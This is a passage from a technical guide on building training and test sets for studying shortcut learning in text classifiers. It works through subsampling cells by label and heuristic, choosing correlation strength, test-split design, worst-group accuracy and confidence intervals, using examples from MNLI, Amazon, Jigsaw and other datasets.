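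5. Use the smaller of the two arms' limits as the size N of both, and draw N × q items at random from each cell, without replacement.
6. Count the cells again in the finished sets and check that no test item is among them.

If a classifier supplies the heuristic's values, the researcher may want to discard uncertain items before counting, but this can remove much of the data. When Landeiro and Culotta kept only the users whose gender their classifier predicted with at least 90% confidence, about half of the training data remained. The remaining items would also tend to be those in which the feature is most obvious.

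Items that share text should go on the same side of the split. Matton and colleagues had several solutions to each mathematics problem, so they first divided the problems into 1,750 for training, 150 for validation and 1,300 for testing, which kept test problems out of the training data. They then took one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem, which balanced the labels.

The benchmark of 10,000 sentence pairs has had symmetrical cells until now. Real counts are seldom so even, so from here on 1,500 of the non-entailment pairs have high overlap and 3,500 have low overlap, instead of 2,000 and 3,000. The researcher reserves 20% of each cell for testing and wants a predictivity of 90%, with each label and each heuristic value making up half of the data:

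| Cell | All pairs | Left for training | q, correlated arm | Limit | q, control arm | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, high overlap | 3,000 | 2,400 | 0.45 | 5,333 | 0.25 | 9,600 |
| Entailment, low overlap | 2,000 | 1,600 | 0.05 | 32,000 | 0.25 | 6,400 |
| Non-entailment, high overlap | 1,500 | 1,200 | 0.05 | 24,000 | 0.25 | 4,800 |
| Non-entailment, low overlap | 3,500 | 2,800 | 0.45 | 6,222 | 0.25 | 11,200 |

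The correlated arm can have at most 5,333 pairs, because the entailments with high overlap run out first. The control arm can have at most 4,800, because it needs many more non-entailments with high overlap. Both arms therefore use 4,800 pairs. In the order of the table, the correlated arm has 2,160, 240, 240 and 2,160 pairs, and the control arm has 1,200 in each cell. Each arm has 2,400 entailments and 2,400 high-overlap pairs, so the arms differ only in how often entailment and high overlap occur together.

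If the correlated arm used its full 5,333 pairs, it would have 11% more data than the control arm, and the extra data could account for some of any difference in accuracy. It also helps to choose a size that makes every count a whole number, which 5,333 does not. When that isn't possible, the researcher has to round, as Matton and colleagues did when 47.5% of 1,300 solutions came to 617.5.

If the researcher shuffles each cell once and draws from the top of the list for both arms, 2,880 of the 4,800 pairs will be the same in both. This overlap reduces the differences that come from the particular texts in each arm. Repeating the procedure with new shuffles shows how much the result depends on the draw.

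A simpler way to make high overlap more predictive is to delete only high-overlap non-entailments, keeping 267 of the 1,200 available. High overlap would then predict entailment 90% of the time, but the share of entailments would rise from 50% to 57%, and low overlap would still predict non-entailment only 64% of the time. A model trained on these data could favour "entailment" because that label is more common.

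The arms can differ in other features even when examples are drawn at random within cells, because the arms weight the cells differently. Suppose half of the high-overlap non-entailments contain a negation, as about half did in MNLI under McCoy and colleagues' strict definition of overlap, and 10% of the pairs in every other cell do. In the control arm, 30% of non-entailments and 10% of entailments would contain a negation, so 75% of the pairs with a negation would be non-entailments. In the correlated arm, only 58% would be. Balancing overlap would have given the control model a stronger negation shortcut, which would help it on the conflicting pairs for which it is meant to be the baseline. The researcher should therefore tabulate a few other features against the label in both arms before training.

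### How strong to make the correlation

The same 8,000 pairs can supply 4,800 at any predictivity from 50% to 100%, so the researcher can compare several strengths without changing the size:

| Predictivity | Largest possible sample | Pairs in each aligned cell at 4,800 | Pairs in each conflicting cell at 4,800 | ρ/(1 − ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,800 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1 |
| 70% | 6,857 | 1,680 | 720 | 2.3 |
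| 90% | 5,333 | 2,160 | 240 | 9 |
| 95% | 5,052 | 2,280 | 120 | 19 |
| 100% | 4,800 | 2,400 | 0 | infinite |

The last column is the factor by which the heuristic should change the odds of a label, calculated with Bayes' rule as for the attorneys and paralegals. It grows slowly at first and then very fast. Raising the predictivity from 90% to 95% more than doubles the factor, although the training sets differ in only 240 of their 4,800 examples. Experiments with different predictivities are therefore hard to compare, even when the percentages are close.

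A 100% correlation is easy to reach, since the researcher only has to keep the examples where the shortcut agrees with the label. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) and *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describe restaurant reviews filtered so that mentions of ambiance always go with positive sentiment. But a perfect correlation leaves no evidence against the shortcut. If the task is to detect entailment and the shortcut is word overlap, both rules fit the labels equally well. The experiment can show which rule the model tends to learn, but a model that learns overlap has not failed to learn from the data.

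The chosen correlation affects which remedies can work. Just Train Twice trains a model, finds the training examples it gets wrong, and gives them more weight in a second round. With a perfect correlation, a first model that follows overlap gets nothing wrong, so the method has nothing useful to reweight. Group DRO minimises the error on the worst-performing group, but it cannot use the groups of conflicting examples if they are empty. Only a remedy that draws on something outside the labelled data, such as what the model learned in pre-training, could work. Comparing remedies at 100% correlation would therefore be unfair to methods that work well when a few conflicting examples exist.

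At 90% predictivity, a model that always follows overlap is wrong on 480 of its training pairs. A remedy can use these pairs, and a model trained without one may learn something from them too. However, a large model can memorise the 480 exceptions and still use overlap everywhere else, so perfect training accuracy doesn't show that it learned the task. Around 90% is a sensible default, with 100% as an additional, harder condition.

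Some remedies need a correlation that varies within the training data. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) takes training data from two or more environments and penalises features whose relation to the label differs between them. Grunenwald and colleagues tested it by selecting examples so that a heuristic was right on 70% of one half of the training data and 90% of the other. In the running example, each half would have 2,400 pairs, with 840 in each aligned cell of the first half and 1,080 in each aligned cell of the second. For a model trained normally on both halves together, the predictivity would be 80%. If both halves had the same predictivity, IRM would have no variation to penalise and would behave like ordinary training. In the tests, the accuracy of IRM-trained models on reversed data tended to rise as the gap between the halves widened.

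### More labels, more values and more heuristics

With N labels and K heuristic values there are N × K cells. Predictivity no longer determines all their sizes, so the researcher also has to decide how to divide the remaining examples among the other labels. The subsampled MNLI of Lamb and colleagues pairs three labels with three genres, which makes nine cells. If the genres are equally common, predictivity is 90% and the other 10% is divided evenly, each of the three aligned cells gets 30% of the data and each of the other six gets 1.7%. In a sample of 4,800 pairs, that is 1,440 and 80 pairs per cell. Within each genre, the favoured label is 18 times as common as either of the others, compared with 9 times when there are two labels, so a predictivity of 90% is a stronger correlation here.

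To make genre independent of the label, the control arm should have the same distribution over all three labels in every genre. If only the entailment rate is fixed at a third, the other two thirds of government texts could still all be neutral. The genre would then rule out contradiction, even though its predictivity for entailment is at the chance level of 1/3.

Extra heuristic values can also create correlations that nobody intended to study. In the mathematics task of Matton and colleagues, the inserted opinion was "correct", "incorrect" or "unsure". They gave the opinion "incorrect" to 95% of incorrect solutions and 5% of correct ones, and divided the rest evenly between the other two opinions. As a result, 47.5% of correct solutions and 2.5% of incorrect ones got "unsure". With equally many correct and incorrect solutions, "unsure" predicted a correct solution with 95% probability,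 as did "correct". Researchers can find such effects by calculating P(Y | S) for every value of S before training.

The number of cells doubles with each two-valued heuristic added, so the smallest cell soon becomes tiny. With two labels, m such heuristics give 2^(m+1) cells, which is 8 for two heuristics, 16 for three and 64 for five. Suppose 20% of the pairs in every cell of the running example contain a negation, and the researcher wants a control arm in which all eight combinations of label, overlap and negation are equally common. Only 240 high-overlap non-entailments with a negation are available for training, so the arm can have at most 240/0.125 = 1,920 pairs, down from 4,800.

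The cells need not be equal, because a heuristic is harmless in the control arm at any prevalence if it is independent of the label. If the researcher leaves negation at 20%, the smallest cell needs only 0.25 × 0.20 = 5% of the data, and the limit returns to 240/0.05 = 4,800. So it is usually best to balance the heuristic under study and keep the others at their natural prevalence. If this still leaves too little data, the researcher can build a separate training set for each heuristic, each with its own control arm.

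Repeating rare items would also fill a small cell, but the model could memorise them. If 40 different pairs filled all 240 places in a conflicting cell, the model would see far less varied evidence against the heuristic than 240 different pairs would provide.

### Filtering on single words: Amazon and Jigsaw

A well-documented use of selection with a perfect correlation comes from Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*. They used Amazon product reviews, labelled positive or negative, and Jigsaw, a set of online comments labelled toxic or not. Only 8% of the Jigsaw comments were toxic, so they first balanced the labels. They drew 50,000 training and 50,000 test items from each source, then filtered the training items to satisfy these conditions:

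- P(positive | the review contains "book") = 1
- P(negative | the review contains "movie") = 1
- P(toxic | the comment contains "people") = 1

Chew and colleagues could keep reviews and comments without these words, so the Amazon heuristic in effect has three values ("book", "movie" or neither). They had to remove reviews containing both words, because these would break one condition or the other. For comparison, they trained a model on a random sample of the original data, the same size as the filtered set.

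They fine-tuned RoBERTa and tested it both on data with the training correlation and on ordinary data in which every item contained at least one of the chosen words:

| Dataset | Training data | Accuracy with the correlation | Accuracy on ordinary items with the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Filtered | 95.7% | 53.3% |
| Amazon | Random sample | 94.8% | 95.6% |
| Jigsaw | Filtered | 86.5% | 50.3% |
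| Jigsaw | Random sample | 85.2% | 82.2% |

The ordinary items include both aligned and conflicting ones. If the two are equally common, a model that always follows the words will score 50%, so scores of 53.3% and 50.3% suggest almost total reliance on them. The random samples were the same size and had the same kinds of text, so a lack of data cannot explain the low scores.

The design is simple to reproduce, but it changes the label balance, because removing the harmless comments that contain "people" makes toxic comments more common. If the word occurs in 20% of comments of each kind, the toxic share rises from 50% to 56%. The comparison model is also trained on data that keeps any original relation between the word and toxicity, whereas a true control arm would make them independent.

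Filtering on a word also selects a topic, so the resulting shortcut is broader than the word itself. The Amazon training data contains no negative reviews with the word "book", so words such as "author" and "chapter" will probably predict positive reviews too. A remedy that neutralised only "book" might leave much of the correlation in place. This difficulty is realistic, because shortcuts in ordinary data also come in clusters.

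Chew and colleagues looked at how fine-tuning moved words in the model's internal representations. Before training on the perfectly correlated data, the nearest neighbours of "movie" included "film" and "music", and afterwards they included "flawed" and "disappointing". With predictivities of 80% and 90%, "book" still moved towards positive words and "movie" towards negative ones, and the effect was stronger at 90%. The model therefore learned the association even when the training data contained exceptions.

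### Why changing labels asks a different question

A researcher can change the labels of conflicting examples instead of discarding them. Bansal, Pruthi and Belinkov (2022) did this with IMDB film reviews in *Measures of Information Reflect Memorization Patterns*. They selected about 6,000 reviews that contained either positive adjectives such as "good" and "excellent" or negative ones such as "bad" and "awful", but not both. The adjectives agreed with the original label in 67% of these reviews. They strengthened the correlation in steps by changing labels among the other 33%, using a parameter α that ranged from 0 to 1. At α = 1, every label matched the adjectives.

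So α is not the predictivity, which is already 67% when α = 0. The share of training labels that agree with the adjectives is 0.67 + 0.33α, while the share that still agree with the original sentiment is 1 − 0.33α:

| α | Labels that agree with the adjectives | Labels that agree with the original sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 84% |
| 0.75 | 92% | 75% |
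| 1 | 100% | 67% |

Above α = 0.5, the adjectives predict the training labels better than the sentiment does, so a model can fit the labels better by following the adjectives. At α = 1, nearly 2,000 of the 6,000 reviews have labels that contradict their original ones, and a model that judged sentiment perfectly would get all of these wrong in training.

Selecting examples does not weaken the link between entailment and the label. In the correlated arm of the running example, entailment agrees with the label for all 4,800 pairs and overlap for 90% of them. To reach the same 90% by changing labels, the researcher would keep all 8,000 pairs and relabel 2,000 of the 2,800 in which overlap and the label disagree. Overlap would then agree with 90% of the labels and entailment with only 75%. A selected training set tests whether a model uses a shortcut that a careful learner should resist, because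 the intended rule fits the data at least as well. With this many changed labels, the experiment tests whether the model will give up the intended rule for one that fits better, which a careful learner has good reason to do.

Changing labels at random has a related effect, because it makes the core feature less reliable without changing the shortcut. As Grunenwald and colleagues increased the share of this label noise, models given ordinary training relied more on the shortcut, and their accuracy fell sharply when the correlation was reversed. The noise had little effect on IRM. Strong shortcut learning reported on data with added noise may therefore be due as much to the noise as to the correlation.

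The design suited Bansal and colleagues' purpose, which was to train a series of models that relied increasingly on a heuristic and test whether the pattern of activity in a model's neurons reveals that reliance. As α rose, accuracy on data without the correlation fell and the activations in the later layers became less varied, with a particularly sharp drop at α = 1. For that purpose, it matters little why a model follows the adjectives. But the same data would be a poor test of a remedy, because a successful remedy would have to make the model disregard a large share of its training labels.

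### Adding a suffix instead of selecting

A researcher can insert a cue, such as a sentence at the end of the text, without discarding examples or changing labels. In the running example, both arms could use the same texts and differ only in which texts have the suffix. Each arm would have up to 8,000 pairs, or fewer if the benchmark's labels were less even and the researcher balanced them. The researcher can assign the suffix at random within each label, so it would not correlate with negation or topic by accident.

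The resulting shortcuts can be very strong. In *Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) added strings such as "amazon.xxx" and "yelp.yyy" to reviews so that the string matched the sentiment 90% of the time in training. When they lowered the match in the test data from 90% to 10%, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of an ordinarily fine-tuned BERT fell from 91 to 38. A simple classifier on a frozen BERT scored 88, 70, 51, 33 and 15 at matches of 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10%, almost exactly what it would score using the string alone.

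Grunenwald and colleagues used both insertion and selection, with the same nominal strengths of 70% and 90% in the two halves of the training data. When they fully reversed the correlations, accuracy fell as follows under ordinary training:

| Task | Inserted words | Selected examples |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness of book reviews | 81% to 12% | 84% to 54% |
| Topic of news articles | 81% to 42% | 93% to 76% |
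| Genre of films from plot descriptions | 81% to 15% | 79% to 21% |

Inserting words did more damage than selecting examples in all three tasks, but the comparison is confounded. The insertion experiments also changed 20% of the labels at random to stop the core feature from dominating, which would have pushed the classifier towards the inserted words. Those words also appeared throughout the text, which made them hard to miss. The results on film plots show that a selected correlation can be nearly as harmful if its feature is easy for the classifier to use.

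A suffix is a good way to check that the training and scoring code works, because the researcher knows exactly where the shortcut is and can make it as strong as necessary. It is less useful for testing remedies, because the label never depends on the suffix and a remedy can therefore succeed by making the model ignore it. Deleting the appended opinion raised the ranking score of Matton and colleagues' fine-tuned models from 0.062 to 0.659 on the reversed mathematics test, close to the 0.688 of models trained on balanced data. Word overlap often affects the label, so making the model ignore it is not an adequate remedy.

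## Building the test splits and scoring them

The same trained model can score 87% or 55%, depending on how often the heuristic is right in the test set. The researcher therefore has to choose the correlation in the test data as carefully as in the training data. In the running example, the held-out fifth of the benchmark contains 600 high-overlap entailments, 400 low-overlap entailments, 300 high-overlap non-entailments and 700 low-overlap non-entailments. Drawing 300 pairs from each cell gives a test set of 1,200, the largest possible with equal cells.

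### Four kinds of test split

A matched split has the same correlation as the training data, so 90% of its pairs are aligned. Researchers get one whenever they hold out a random part of the training set. Like any in-distribution test, it cannot show whether the model uses the shortcut. Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* that the validation sets used to guide development often have the same problem.

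In a balanced split, the heuristic is independent of the label. Waterbirds, an image benchmark of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, has a balanced test set. *Just Train Twice* (2021) reports that 95% of the waterbirds in the benchmark's training data appear on water, compared with half in the test data. A model that only follows the heuristic scores 50% on a balanced split with two equally common labels. Scores between 50% and 100% are ambiguous. For example, a model that scores 71% could be 71% accurate on both aligned and conflicting examples, or 91% accurate on aligned examples and 51% on conflicting ones.

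A reversed split has a correlation of the same strength in the opposite direction, so only 10% of the pairs are aligned. An early example is ColoredMNIST, a set of coloured digits with versions labelled +90%, +80% and −90% for the strength and direction of the correlation between colour and label. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that standard methods did well on the first two versions and poorly on the third. Relying on the shortcut greatly lowers accuracy on a reversed split, so the split is good at exposing that reliance.

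A high score on a reversed split can still mislead, because a model that always answered the opposite of the heuristic would score 90%. In the clinical prediction experiments of *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), one comparison model did exceptionally well on the reversed data because it relied completely on the reversed correlation, and it would have failed on data with the original correlation.

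The last option is to test only on conflicting examples. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* does this with 4,279 restaurant reviews that break the link between ambiance and positive sentiment. Such a split gives the most precise estimate of accuracy where the heuristic fails. However, a low score could also mean that the model is bad at the task, and only aligned examples can rule that out.

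### Accuracy as a weighted average of the cells

The researcher does not need to build all four splits, because the accuracies in the four cells determine the accuracy on every one of them. Let a(y, s) be the model's accuracy on examples with label y and heuristic value s, and let Q(y, s) be the share of a test split that falls in that cell. If the split has N examples, the cell contains N × Q(y, s) of them, and the model gets N × Q(y, s) × a(y, s) right. Every example belongs to exactly one cell, so adding the four numbers and dividing by N gives

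accuracy on Q = Σ Q(y, s) × a(y, s)

When labels and heuristic values are both balanced, each aligned cell has weight ρ/2 and each conflicting cell has weight (1 − ρ)/2, where ρ is the predictivity in the test split. If A is the average accuracy of the two aligned cells and C that of the two conflicting cells, then

accuracy at ρ = ρA + (1 − ρ)C = C + ρ(A − C)

Accuracy is therefore a straight line in ρ, and its slope is the shortcut gap.

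A hypothetical heuristic model always follows overlap. A task model ignores overlap and judges entailment correctly on 85% of examples in every cell. A mixed model follows overlap on a random 40% of examples and otherwise behaves like the task model. Its accuracy is 0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 85% = 91% on aligned examples and 0.6 × 85% = 51% on conflicting ones.

| | Heuristic model | Task model | Mixed model |
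|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned examples | 100% | 85% | 91% |
| Conflicting examples | 0% | 85% | 51% |
| Matched split (ρ = 90%) | 90% | 85% | 87% |
| Balanced split (ρ = 50%) | 50% | 85% | 71% |
| Reversed split (ρ = 10%) | 10% | 85% | 55% |
| Shortcut gap | 100 points | 0 points | 40 points |

The mixed model beats the task model in-distribution, and the heuristic model beats both. Following overlap raises accuracy whenever overlap is right more often than the model would be without it, which here happens when the predictivity ρ is above 85%. A new test set with a ρ of 87% would count as out-of-distribution but still rank the three models in the same misleading order.

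This may affect many published benchmarks. In several popular ones, models with higher in-distribution accuracy also do better on the shifted test data, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that the pattern arises because those test sets lack harmful shifts in the spurious correlation, so it is not evidence that shortcuts do little harm. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* gives theoretical support for using test data in which the correlation is reversed or much weaker.

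Readers can compute the accuracy for any other mixture if a paper reports all four cells. For example, 65% of the original 10,000 pairs are aligned, so the mixed model would score 0.65 × 91% + 0.35 × 51% = 77% on the unselected benchmark. Scores on two splits of known strength are enough to recover A and C, but not the separate cells. For the frozen BERT classifier of Yu and colleagues, a straight line through the scores at matches of 90% and 10% gives about 97 on aligned reviews and 6 on conflicting ones, and it comes within a point of the scores at the three strengths in between.

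The calculation assumes that the examples within each cell come from the same pool. It would not predict the mixed model's accuracy on HANS, whose conflicting pairs have different sentence structures from those in MNLI.

Papers also need to say how they weighted the groups in "average accuracy". *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) measures accuracy on each Waterbirds group in the test set, then weights the groups by their shares of the training data, because the smallest group would otherwise have too few images for a reliable estimate. *DRoP* (2024), a study of discarding training data, reports both this weighted average and the plain share of test answers that are correct. The mixed model would score 87% with the weighted average and 71% with the plain share.

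### Shortcut gap, worst-group accuracy and shortcut answers

A model that guesses and the task model both have a shortcut gap (A − C) of zero, so the gap is only informative alongside the two accuracies. Some papers use "gap" for a different quantity. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) aims to minimise the difference between average and worst-group accuracy. For the mixed model, that difference is 36 points with matched weights and 20 points with balanced weights, while the shortcut gap is 40 points.

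Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the cell where it does worst. It is 0% for the heuristic model, 85% for the task model and 51% for the mixed model. The measure works for any number of cells, so Ravuru and Srivastava can report one figure for the 16 combinations of two labels and eight identities in CivilComments. But a group can have low accuracy because its examples are hard, rather than because the model relies on a shortcut. When Bell and colleagues trained BERT normally on MNLI, its accuracy varied between groups with a standard deviation of 10.8 points, but discouraging the known correlation did not improve its accuracy on the worst group.

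A cell's overall score can also hide failures on part of the cell. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched shifted test sets and found coherent subsets on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy tended to do worse, even though such models tended to do better on the full sets. In the running example, the high-overlap non-entailments with a negation could be such a subset, so they are worth scoring separately.

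The rate of shortcut answers is the share of test examples on which the model gives the answer the heuristic predicts. With two labels, every wrong answer on a conflicting example is a shortcut answer, so the rate on these examples is 100% minus accuracy. If there are more possible answers, the rate helps distinguish reliance on the shortcut from other mistakes.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) use this measure in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*. They trained small models to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions, writing out every step, with most answers a digit from 0 to 9. In the training data, some other feature of the written steps always matched the final answer, and in the test data it no longer did. When that feature was an intermediate result, the model got 7.0% of the test answers right and copied the intermediate result 92.7% of the time. When it was the sum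 of the last three intermediate results, the model got 1.0% right and gave that sum 79.7% of the time, so at least 19% of its answers were wrong for some other reason. Accuracy alone would have suggested that the model relied more on the second shortcut.

They also trained a version that was given only the current step, which hid the shortcut. This version scored between 86.0% and 99.7% on the study's six test sets, so the problems themselves were not too hard.

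### Why accuracy near zero differs from chance

If the two labels are equally common, a model that has learned nothing gets about half of the conflicting examples right. A model that gets nearly all of them wrong must be using something that consistently points to the wrong label. When the set is built so that the heuristic always points to the wrong label, accuracy near zero is strong evidence that the model relies on the heuristic.

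In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network used in most language models, to classify the sum of five whole numbers as odd or even. The shortcut was to check whether the largest number is odd or even. They tested each model on 2,048 examples where the shortcut was always right (the aligned set) and 2,048 where it was always wrong (the conflicting set). When the shortcut was right for 70% or 90% of the training examples, models with one layer averaged 90–100% on the aligned set and only 1–20% on the conflicting set. This gap lasted for all 15,000 passes through the training data.

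Chance accuracy is much harder to interpret. The mixed model solves the task on most items, but it scores 51% on conflicting examples, which is close to guessing. Its 91% on aligned examples distinguishes it from a guesser, which would score 50% there too.

Models can also fail without having learned the shortcut. Chou and Hoang trained two-layer models with two attention heads, the components that choose which parts of the input to combine. When the shortcut was right for half of the training examples, and so carried no information, none of the 30 runs reached 100% on the conflicting set, and the researchers found no strong shortcut mechanism inside these models. When the shortcut was right for 90% of the examples, all 30 models learned it early, but 23 later reached 100% on the conflicting set.

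Their explanation is shortcut saturation. Once the shortcut fits the aligned examples almost perfectly, they hardly influence further training. The conflicting examples still produce large errors, so they increasingly determine what the model learns. By the end of training, the gradient from the conflicting examples was about 17 times as large as the gradient from the aligned ones, while in the balanced runs the two were roughly equal. This evidence is correlational, and the researchers did not intervene to test the mechanism.

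A control model in the subsampling method can therefore fail to learn the task, which would make it a poor baseline. This may be less common with pre-trained language models, which have usually learned something about the task already. Even in these small models, the problem depended on the task's difficulty. When the numbers ranged from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 19, all ten balanced runs of the two-layer, two-head model succeeded. Researchers should still check the control model's accuracy before using it to interpret other models' accuracy.

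Scores also depend on when in training the model is tested. With stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, 21 of 30 runs reached 100% on the conflicting set at some point, but 15 of those later fell back to near-shortcut performance. Evaluators therefore have to decide beforehand how they will choose which version of the model to test. Choosing by reversed accuracy would amount to tuning on the test.

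### Tests in which only the cue changes

Aligned and conflicting examples are different texts, so one group may be harder than the other. A paired test avoids this by scoring each text twice, with the cue pointing to the right label once and to the wrong label once. Let b be the share of texts that the model gets right only with the aligned cue, and c the share that it gets right only with the conflicting cue. With two labels,

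shortcut gap = b − c
flip rate = b + c

The flip rate is the share of answers that change. If the mixed model's cue were a removable sentence instead of word overlap, b would be 40% and c would be 0%, so the flip rate and the gap would both be 40%. If b and c were each 10%, the flip rate would be 20% and the gap would be zero. That would suggest the model is unstable and does not consistently follow the cue.

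*Belief-Sim* (2026), a paper on simulating which demographic groups believe misinformation, reports how often a model's answer changes when a shortcut feature is removed or altered. On one dataset, a fully fine-tuned Qwen model changed 11% of its answers, while a version with training limited to its final classification layer changed none. The paper also reports the average absolute change in probability, which can reveal reliance on the shortcut too weak to change an answer, but also counts random fluctuations. Ravuru and Srivastava use the signed change towards the heuristic's label, so unrelated fluctuations tend to cancel out, and apply a paired t-test.

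Matton and colleagues calculate how large the change should be using the same Bayes factor as in the attorneys and paralegals example. If an inserted cue matches balanced labels 90% of the time, the factor is 9 for one version of the cue and 1/9 for the other, so switching from the second to the first should multiply an ideal model's odds by 81. If the text's content favours neither label, the prediction would move from 10% to 90%. A much smaller change would mean that the model relies on the cue less than the cue's predictive value in training justifies.

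Selecting texts from a benchmark cannot produce such pairs, because each text has only one value of the heuristic. Somebody would have to rewrite a high-overlap premise and hypothesis to lower their overlap, which may change whether the premise entails the hypothesis. When the heuristic is negation, the edit should often change the label. The researcher can select aligned and conflicting texts of similar length and topic, but they will still be different texts.

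Paired tests work best when the cue is separate from the content. Matton and colleagues could use a fixed rule to swap the opinion that follows each mathematical solution, so their matched, balanced and reversed splits contain the same 2,600 solutions. Changing gender in the 582 biographies was harder. One language model rewrote the text, another judged the result, and five automatic checks followed, including checks for length and leftover gender markers.

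### The reference models a result needs

A remedy's score means little without at least three other models: the base model before fine-tuning, the control arm, and a model trained on the correlated data without a remedy. Matton and colleagues tested all three on the occupation task. Their ranking scores, where 0.5 is chance, are averages over six language models:

| Model | Matched | Balanced | Reversed |
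|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.814 | 0.789 | 0.762 |
| Trained on balanced data | 0.958 | 0.949 | 0.938 |
| Trained on correlated data | 0.988 | 0.747 | 0.271 |
| Trained on correlated data, with remedy | 0.921 | 0.924 | 0.930 |

The base model already did slightly better when gender matched the usual correlation, so a small difference between splits after training would not prove that the new data caused it. Base models may also favour one answer format, so Matton and colleagues tested their base model twice, with the letters A and B swapped, and averaged the results.

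The model trained on balanced data shows what a model can learn from the task without the shortcut. It scores 0.958 on the matched split, compared with 0.988 for the model trained on correlated data, just as the task model scores lower than the mixed model. On the balanced split, however, the model trained on correlated data scores lower than even the base model.

The remedy lowers the matched score from 0.988 to 0.921. A successful remedy should lower this score, because it stops the model from using a helpful feature, so the fair comparison is with the control arm. This comparison can also make a result look less impressive. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, some remedies beat ordinary training under extreme correlations but remained far below a model trained without the correlation.

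These ranking scores do not follow the weighted-average rule. The midpoint between 0.988 and 0.271 is 0.63, but the balanced score is 0.747. A ranking score compares examples of one label with examples of the other, so it depends on pairs of cells. Papers that use it should also report accuracy by cell.

In the running example, suppose the control model scores 88% on aligned pairs and 82% on conflicting ones because the conflicting texts are harder. Then 6 points of the mixed model's 40-point gap would have appeared without the induced correlation, which probably caused the other 34. If a remedy brought the mixed model's scores to 80% and 74%, it would have removed those 34 points but left the model 8 points worse than the control on both kinds of pair.

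Applying the remedy to the control model helps to find the source of such a loss. Matton and colleagues averaged predictions over edited biographies for models trained without a correlation, and the score was 0.950, compared with 0.949 without averaging. The remedy therefore barely changed the score when there was no shortcut to remove.

A benchmark can test a remedy only if a model trained without that remedy fails on some part of it. Bell and colleagues make this a condition for a valid benchmark. ImageNetBG, an image benchmark with varying backgrounds, did not meet the condition, because the standard deviation of an ordinarily trained model's accuracy across groups was only 0.65 points.

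### Confidence intervals for cells of 300

With 300 pairs in a cell, chance alone can move the measured accuracy by several points. The Wilson method, which Yang and colleagues use, gives these 95% intervals and remains sensible near 0% and 100%:

| Correct out of 300 | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 1.3% |
| 153 | 51% | 45.4% to 56.6% |
| 255 | 85% | 80.5% to 88.6% |
| 273 | 91% | 87.2% to 93.7% |
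| 300 | 100% | 98.7% to 100% |

The shortcut gap compares 600 aligned pairs with 600 conflicting ones. Its standard error is

√[A(1 − A)/600 + C(1 − C)/600]

which gives the mixed model a gap of 40 points, plus or minus 4.6. For the task model the margin is 4.0 points, so a measured gap of 3 would be compatible with no reliance at all.

The mixed model's two-point lead on the matched split would be too small to establish with this test set. If the two models' errors were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be about 3.3 points. The task model's 14-point lead on the balanced split would be well outside its margin of about 3.1 points.

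Equal cells make better use of the test data than an actual matched split. To keep 90% of the pairs aligned, the researcher could combine the 600 aligned pairs with only about 67 conflicting ones, and the margin of error for an accuracy of 51% on the conflicting pairs would grow to 12 points. The matched occupation test of Matton and colleagues has 15 biographies in each conflicting cell, so a single answer changes the cell's accuracy by nearly 7 points.

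Measured worst-group accuracy tends to be too low because it is the lowest of several noisy measurements. If the task model's true accuracy is 85% in all four cells, the lowest of the four measurements will be about 83% on average. With 16 independent cells of the same size, it would be about 81%. Comparisons between models should therefore use the same cells, with the same number of examples in each.

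When two models answer the same items, a paired analysis usually gives a narrower confidence interval for the difference between their scores. Matton and colleagues resampled the test set 2,000 times and compared methods on the same resample each time. For mathematics, they resampled whole problems, keeping each problem's correct and incorrect solutions together, because solutions to the same problem are not independent.

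None of these intervals covers variation between training runs. In Chou and Hoang's experiment, identical settings produced 23 runs that solved every conflicting example at some point and 7 that never did. Testing one run on more examples would not reveal this difference, so the researcher should repeat training with several random seeds and report each result.

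## Checking that the model took up the shortcut

A remedy can reduce a model's reliance on a shortcut only if the model relies on it. Before testing any remedy, the researcher should train an unprotected model on the correlated data and show that its shortcut gap is clearly larger than the control model's. The difference between the two gaps is the uptake, the part of the unprotected model's gap that the induced correlation caused. For the mixed model in the running example, the uptake is 34 points, with a margin of error of about 6 points if the two models' errors are independent.

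A convenient summary of a remedy is the share of lost accuracy that it restores on conflicting examples:

recovered share = (remedy − unprotected) / (control − unprotected)

If the control model scores 82% and the mixed model 51%, a remedy that raises the score to 74% recovers 23 of the 31 lost points, or about three quarters. If the mixed model had instead scored 80%, a remedy that scored 82% would appear to recover the whole loss, although a difference of two points could easily be chance.

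### Varying the strength of the correlation

The best way to check uptake is a dose-response run, which repeats the same training at several predictivities and plots the shortcut gap for each. The researcher can train on 4,800 pairs at predictivities of 50%, 70%, 90%, 95%, 99% and 100%, with at least three random seeds for each. The 50% set is the control. At 99%, each conflicting cell still has 24 pairs. The researcher tests every model on the same 300 pairs from each cell.

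Plotting the gap against ln[ρ/(1 − ρ)], the amount by which the heuristic should shift the log-odds of a label, spreads out the strongest correlations. The strengths from 50% to 99% then fall at 0, 0.8, 2.2, 2.9 and 4.6. A perfect correlation has no finite position on this scale, so it needs its own column.

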